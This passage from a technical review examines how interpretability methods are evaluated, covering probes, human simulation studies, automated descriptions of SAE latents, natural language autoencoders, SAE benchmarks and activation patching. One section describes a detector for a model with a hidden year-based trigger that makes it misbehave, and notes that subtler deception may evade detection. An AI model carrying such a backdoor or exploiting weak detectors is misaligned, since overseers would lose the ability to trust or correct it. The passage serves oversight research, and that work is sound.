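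Probes that try to detect whether a model saw a text during training have a similar problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses one that scored 69.8, where 50 is chance. The texts the model had seen were older than the ones it had not, so topic and style could separate them. Other researchers had found that classifiers with no access to the model do well on such data. On texts from a single source with no difference in date, the probe scored 54.0 and 51.9, though the model had seen those texts only once or twice, so there may also have been less memory to detect.

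### Probes as detectors

Barez and colleagues defend probes on the grounds that someone who wants to detect dangerous behaviour may not care whether the model uses the information the probe picks up. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when it gave 2024. Researchers built a detector from pairs of prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but the detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%.

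The detector never saw the test prompts' format in training, so it couldn't have learned that format as a shortcut. Its creators thought it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Deception that changes the activations less could be much harder to detect.

A detector doesn't have to read a cause of the behaviour, but it does have to keep working when conditions change. That requires tests on data from new sources, with topic, wording and length matched between harmful and harmless examples. Braun's standard is that someone who sees only the text should be unable to tell the two sets apart. Where that isn't possible, the probe should at least beat the best classifier that uses only surface features:

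advantage = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the surface-only classifier

This comparison needs its own error bars. The p-value of Braun's one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once he accounted for uncertainty in the baseline.

The false alarm rate also matters, and AUROC doesn't measure it. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 99 of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Causal evidence can still help, because a probe that reads something the behaviour depends on is less likely to fail when the wording changes.

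## Predicting behaviour from an explanation

If an explanation describes how a model works, it should help people predict what the model will do. Researchers test this by giving people the explanation and comparing their predictions with the model's behaviour. The correct answers come from the model itself, which avoids the main problem with object outlines. However, people can also make predictions from what they already know. Someone who sees a photograph of a husky can guess, without reading any explanation, that a good classifier will output "husky".

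### Tests with people

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output would change if the input changed.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether results from forward simulation carry over to real decisions. The task was to judge from a photograph of a meal whether fat made up at least a given share of its nutrients. The researchers scripted an AI system's answers to be right 75% of the time, and the system explained each answer by either showing four similar meals or listing the main ingredients.

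In the first online experiment, 183 participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 participants judged the meals themselves: 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
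| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

In the prediction task, accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation, and 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though people caught fewer of its mistakes. A designer relying on the prediction task would have missed the difference in accuracy, and one relying on preferences in the decision task would have chosen the worse explanation.

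Explanations did help people make better decisions. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its answer alone and 74% with its answer and an explanation. But people could have done about as well by always accepting the AI's answer.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but both online experiments gave the same main results when the researchers repeated them. The study tests whether explanations are useful rather than faithful, because the answers were scripted and there was no computation to explain.

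Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers test explanations on simulated users first. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used small decision trees that learned from ten examples how to answer questions with the help of an explanation. The trees predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. The researchers then tested these predictions on 156 people, who answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens. The experiment confirmed 7 of the 17 effects and found none in the opposite direction.

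Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 of the 17 effects held. This figure is less reliable because the researchers selected people by their scores. The median group had only 10 people, so some unconfirmed effects may be real but too small to detect.

The study also suggests that the best explanation depends on what people have to predict. Suppose a patient's risk score generally rises with some measurement but dips in places. At one of those dips, a locally faithful explanation might correctly show that the score is falling, although a larger increase in the measurement would raise it. The simulated users and the better-performing participants did better at counterfactual simulation with explanations that captured the general trend. But both groups did best with the most faithful explanation when they had to find out whether a model had used a forbidden feature.

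### Descriptions that language models write and score

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers show a language model passages that strongly activate a latent and ask it for a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages.

Suppose a latent responds to pets, but the passages that activate it most all mention dogs, so the description is "breeds of dog". In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the language model predicts a number for every word:

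| | My | husky | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction from "breeds of dog" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the two rows, which is 0.88 here although the description misses the cat.

Detection scoring takes less compute because the language model only decides which passages contain a word that activates the latent. If the latent activates on "husky", the model should choose "My husky chased a cat" and not "The cat slept". Fuzzing marks words in a passage, and the language model decides whether those words activate the latent. It should accept "My «husky» chased a cat" and reject "My husky «chased» a cat".

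All three scores depend on which passages the researchers test. If they use only those with the highest activations, the explanation "breeds of dog" will look perfect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's top-activating sentences often suggested a clear concept, but its top sentences from a different dataset suggested another one.

A description that predicts a neuron's activations well may not predict the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested both kinds of prediction, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates on new text. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions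 implied.

### Good descriptions of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores against random baselines. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained models fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so a word never produced the same input twice. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE.

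For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This difference helps reconcile the overlap with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues speculate that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe.

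Many latents in random networks seem to respond to only one or a few words. A random network still processes the word "however" consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. A language model then describes the latent as "the word 'however'" and predicts its activations almost perfectly. As with probes on random networks, this success is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Predicting activations this way fails in the control, where words have no consistent embedding.

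To detect such latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different words. If p is each word's share of the total:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p

A latent that responds only to "however" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

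The noise control also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. It is more informative when the description score is also good. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

### Models that put activations into words

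Some newer methods have a language model describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns an activation into a short text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. Researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

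One way to evaluate these methods is to ask questions with known answers. But a correct answer may come from the input text or from the describing model's own knowledge, in which case it reveals nothing new about the model under study.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) poses questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a describer trained to answer questions about activations averaged 64%, as did an ordinary copy of the model given the original text instead of the activations.

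They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, a process researchers call text inversion. Answers based only on the reconstructed text matched or beat the describer's on four of the six kinds of question. Text inversion could therefore explain the describer's scores, but the experiment doesn't show that the describer does this internally.

To test whether the describer was relying on its own knowledge, Li and colleagues taught a model facts about invented people. The describer identified the people's countries 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes associated with their names, but only 3% of the time when the model had learned shuffled facts, so it had apparently been guessing from the names.

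They also tried the reverse, pairing a describer that had learned about invented people with a model that had not. The describer still gave the "right" facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but a faithful describer would not have reported facts the model had never learned.

Describers may have failed on invented people partly because the activations contained little readable information. In a related test, a linear probe trained on the activations was only 18% to 38% accurate.

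### Controls for text inversion

A better control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a model that researchers had trained to hint at different secret words without saying them. When the copies were given the same text, the describer named each copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions examined. Text inversion can't explain this, because the text was identical for every copy.

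Researchers still need to check how often the describer mentions a word when it isn't the secret word. In a similar experiment, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found "book" in 40% of one model's descriptions when the secret word was something else, so a high success rate for "book" would mean little.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to write questions that could not be answered from the text in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the later part, giving the describer only activations from the earlier part. In a separate test, they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the describer scored 2.10 out of 5, better than the model did when answering the same question from the full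 text. With only the last activation, the describer scored 1.26.

Accuracy can also make a describer look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues' describers tended to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question, so the original describer was only 50% accurate on a test for flattery. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and its AUROC was 0.83.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a more favourable comparison with text. Bazzani and Mossing asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions than when it read the text itself.

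They interpret this as knowledge that the model has but can't report. That may be right, but the describer could also have learned in training to make inferences that the original model does not make. The advantage over reading the text also depends on which model reads it, since the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

### Useful descriptions with false claims

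In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic found that descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) became more informative during training but still made many false claims about the input. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their question tests, so they use the tests mainly to compare NLAs with one another.

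*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately on four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge given only the NLA's description answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly, and picked the input text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims.

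A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model, which could represent something the text never mentions. But some claims were plainly wrong. Given a sentence about a performer's real name, one NLA conveyed the subject correctly but gave several made-up names.

Lek and colleagues also check whether a description conveys more than the general topic. They swap in the description of a similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book", and compute

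separation = log(probability of the correct answer with the right description ÷ probability with the swapped one)

A description that mentions only a loan of a book scores zero. In their own NLAs, the average separation rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 during training. A separation of 1.2 means the right description makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. The rise shows that the descriptions became more specific, even as the share of unsupported claims grew.

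NLA training allows this because it rewards only accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a false sentence can score as well as a true one if both produce the same reconstruction. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this. One NLA started from deliberately false descriptions and another from ordinary ones. After training, the first accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations and the second for 70%, but only 0.7% of the first's claims and 7.6% of the second's were true. The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. The experiment used one small model, and Anthropic's own NLAs make true claims more often.

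Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number in a prompt that indicated even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random change. This is good evidence that the NLA can turn those words into a direction that affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since the same edit might work on any description that mentions a reward.

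### Predicting what a different prompt would do

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions help explain a model's mistakes. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model answered the last question incorrectly, a judge read the NLA's description and decided whether the mark had influenced the model. The researchers determined whether the mark had actually influenced the model by removing it and running the model again.

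Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method did not help. They cite a similar finding by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who tested several methods that use activations, including NLAs. None was better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. Alternatively, the information may be there, but current methods may fail to put it into words.

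## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check an SAE's latents against. The training objective can't replace this list, because it only rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks of proxy tasks for SAEs. In 2026, two papers tested these benchmarks.

### What an SAE minimises

Given an activation x, a standard SAE computes

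h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D·h + b_D

Here h lists how active each latent is, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of W_D is one latent's direction, with length 1. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises latent activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from only its first few thousand latents, which encourages those latents to represent general concepts.

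A low loss does not show that the SAE found the right concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by having a separate latent for every possible activation, like a lookup table.

Sometimes the training objective favours the wrong latents. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two directions at right angles, and a text about pigs produces an activation equal to their sum. An SAE with one latent for each concept reconstructs this activation with both latents at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A second SAE, with one latent for the combined direction and another for mammals other than pigs, reconstructs it equally well with a single latent at about 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second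 SAE, although its "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

### The SAEBench scores

SAEBench has eight metrics, including reconstruction and a measure of absorption. Five of the others matter most here.

Sparse probing finds the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on only those latents. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept.

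Spurious correlation removal, based on a debiasing method called SHIFT, starts with a probe that has learned to identify professions partly from gender. Zeroing the latents most associated with gender should make the probe more accurate on unbiased data.

Targeted probe perturbation trains a probe for each of several classes, such as four professions, and removes the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is how much that probe's accuracy falls minus the average fall for the other probes.

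Automatic description is the detection scoring from the previous section, in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts which texts activate it.

RAVEL tests causal editing. The researcher changes latents to alter one fact about an entity and checks that other facts survive. For example, an edit might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan while preserving the fact that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

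Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that reconstruction predicted the other scores poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than several rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and description scores generally improved, while absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the metrics into one number because they consider any weighting arbitrary, and they acknowledge that the tests with labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

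### Good reconstruction without the true features

With synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right features, because they chose the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) represents features as 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of, on average, about 34 of these directions, each multiplied by a random strength. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form trees, so that, for example, a "golden retriever" feature can appear only if "dog" does.

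They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. To score them, they pair each latent with a different true feature so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and compute

MCC = average of |w·d| over all pairs

where w is the latent's direction and d is the feature's. A perfect match scores 1. A second score, F1, combines two rates: how often the feature is present when the latent is active, and how often the latent is active when the feature is present.

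Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit the overlaps. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction, as on SAEBench.

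*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones, 20. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

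Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common. The training objective rewards this because, at the frequencies they chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rare ones.

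It's less clear which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The designs with better reconstruction also tended to recover features better. So reconstruction scores may sometimes rank SAEs correctly, even though a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found most of the features.

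### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

To test SAEs on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and trained ordinary SAEs on it. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and froze part of the SAE at random values, in three ways:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction fixed. Only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, can learn.
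- The Frozen Encoder fixes the weights that determine what each latent responds to. The SAE can learn only thresholds and directions.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.

They trained these variants and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The paper's headline is that the frozen variants nearly match trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on description, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different variants, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma show:

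| | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen variant matches the trained SAE on every measure. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail to change the target but leave everything else alone, so the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is poor. On the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the frozen variants' similar scores there mean little.

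Across all designs, layers and starting values, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the Frozen Decoder in the table from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they were not purely random. Using this distribution raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder gives the most striking results, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions can almost never reach the true features. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and they calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently.

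But a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction at that limit has the form

new direction = 0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × learned direction

where the learned direction can be anything at right angles to the start. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE stayed close to its starting directions for the first 5% of training, by which time it already explained 80% of the variance. So the Soft-Frozen Decoder may resemble an ordinary SAE that stopped training early.

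This objection doesn't fully explain the results. With a limit of 0.95, the learned part shrank from 0.6 to about 0.31, but causal editing still scored 0.68 and sparse probing 0.64. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can do well on these tests when its directions are far from the true features, but much weaker evidence that learning makes no difference, because the encoder was trained throughout.

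A control in Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, is more fully random. It randomises all of an SAE's weights and sets a threshold so that the usual number of latents is active. Another control keeps the trained SAE but shuffles the directions among the latents:

| | Trained | Shuffled directions | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
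| Automatic description | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE does worse on every test, so the scores reflect learning, although its 0.744 on sparse probing might look respectable to someone who didn't know the baseline. The shuffled SAE gets the same probing and description scores as the original because neither test uses the decoder. Anyone who steers a model with a latent's direction based on its description is therefore relying on something the description test didn't check. The two tests were also unlikely to expose the Frozen Decoder, whose encoder had learned normally. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant baseline for them, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on description.

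Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three frozen variants alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score. This seems sensible, as long as readers know which parts of the SAE each score depends on.

### Noise, training and a perfect dictionary

Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, checked whether the SAEBench scores behave as measures of quality should. He tested the five scores above and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

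He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s estimated from only five runs, the scores of two SAEs must differ by about 3.93 × s before a single comparison is reliable at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
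| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. In the frozen-baseline comparison, the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 on one-latent sparse probing is smaller than the 0.035 the table gives as the smallest reliable difference, so the test may be too noisy to separate the two SAEs.

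Chanin then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens each. A measure of quality should rise as an SAE trains. Targeted probe perturbation rose when he removed the standard 10 latents, but fell for all four SAEs when he removed 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal fell for two of the four even at the standard setting.

These four SAEs were deliberately very different. Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one training setting, which is closer to the choices researchers usually face. He trained each one three times. He could confidently distinguish the differences between settings from chance on only 7 of 34 scores, 4 of which measured reconstruction. The others were RAVEL and two versions of the 113-dataset probing score. On several of the remaining scores, a different SAE scored best in each of the three training runs. The average correlation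 between the scores' rankings was also lower, at 0.08 for the similar SAEs compared with 0.44 for the very different ones.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores on artificial versions of three tests with how well they had recovered the true features, as measured by MCC. Sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation with MCC of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of task. For targeted probe perturbation at the standard setting, the correlation was −0.03. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 when he removed 10 latents but −0.64 when he removed 500, so better SAEs then tended to score worse.

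He also built a perfect dictionary out of the 4,096 most common true features, with the correct activity for each. At the standard setting, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. This may be because a perfect dictionary has a single latent for a simple spurious feature, so removing ten latents also removes up to nine that the probe may need.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The evidence against spurious correlation removal is somewhat mixed, because its correlation with the truth at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across altered versions of the synthetic data, with only five SAEs in each. But a score that depends so much on details nobody knows for a real model is hard to use. Following the advice would also remove one reason to favour Matryoshka SAEs, although they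 also did well on RAVEL and sparse probing.

Sparse probing over 113 datasets came out best overall, but it cannot detect shuffled directions. The synthetic test used 92 artificial tasks in place of the real datasets, so its results support sparse probing as a method more than these particular datasets. Probing scores can also hit a ceiling. On single-feature tasks with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

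### Latents that change with wording or training

An SAE could do well on all these tests and still have latents too unstable to use in an explanation. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. When they raised the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 to 128 in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average rate for rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while reconstruction improved.

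Many latents in the larger SAEs were barely above the activation cutoff, so a small change in wording could push them below it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these latents may respond to the wording itself, and so should switch off when it changes. But a researcher who chose between these SAEs by reconstruction would have picked the one whose rare latents were less stable.

Latents can also differ between training runs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the directions that SAEs learn from different random seeds. With limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between directions from different runs was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

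### SAE probes against logistic regression

Most of these benchmarks compare SAEs with one another, so even a reliable score wouldn't show that the best SAE is better than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs against simpler methods on the 113 datasets that the newer probing score uses. The tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

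For each task, the researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. To build the SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how adding SAE probes to the available methods changes test performance for a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data. This avoids the bias of comparing the best of many SAE probes with a baseline on the test data, where one of them might win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly lower than without SAE probes.

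SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels flipped. They might have been more helpful with such poor data because a few latents that already represent concepts should be harder to overfit. They also often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase.

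Some earlier evidence in favour of SAEs may have come from weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in the text, the probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use every token too. Similarly, an SAE latent revealed that many sentences in a grammar dataset were mislabelled, but logistic regression also found such errors. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did.

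These results count against using SAEs to build probes, as do similar ones from other groups, including a Google DeepMind team that then gave SAE research a lower priority. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the right features. Kantamneni and colleagues note that probing is a proxy, and that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. SynthSAEBench gives some support for the second point. Logistic regression on its activations reached an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, which was trained without labels. A perfect dictionary would score 1, so even the true features could improve on logistic regression by only 0.026.

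## Activation patching and learned subspaces

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a model relies on the information that a probe can find. But they now often train the intervention too, and a trained intervention can succeed by making the model do something it doesn't normally do.

### From whole activations to single directions

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete both of these texts:

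- Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to
- John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to

The answer is "Mary" for both texts, but the repeated name, "John", is the second name in the first text and the first name in the second. Earlier research found that GPT-2 computes the position of the repeated name and avoids the name in that position. If we run the first text (the base) but give the model the position from the second (the source), it should avoid "Mary" and answer "John".

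Whole-state patching replaces the base text's entire activation at one place in the model with the source text's. If the answer changes to "John", that activation carries the position. But the activation may hold plenty of other information, so researchers also patch along a single direction v of length 1:

new h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) × v

For example, if the base activation is (1, 4), the source activation is (6, 2) and v is (1, 0), the new activation is (6, 4). Only the first number comes from the source.

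Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, such as "find the position of the repeated name, then give the other name". The algorithm predicts what the model should answer after each patch. DAS keeps the model fixed and adjusts v to make those answers more probable:

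loss = −average of log p(predicted answer after patching)

To patch several directions at once, DAS learns a rotation of the activation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patched runs that give the predicted answer ÷ all patched runs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use IIA to measure faithfulness in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their results show that a perfect score can be weak evidence if the proposed algorithm is too simple. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested whether each layer held the total. This hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, even though the early layers still stored the three numbers separately, because swapping all three numbers has the same effect on the answer as swapping their total.

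### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching a direction can produce the right answer through a route the network never uses. Their simplest example has three units and returns whatever number x it receives:

units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 also varies with the input, but it is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

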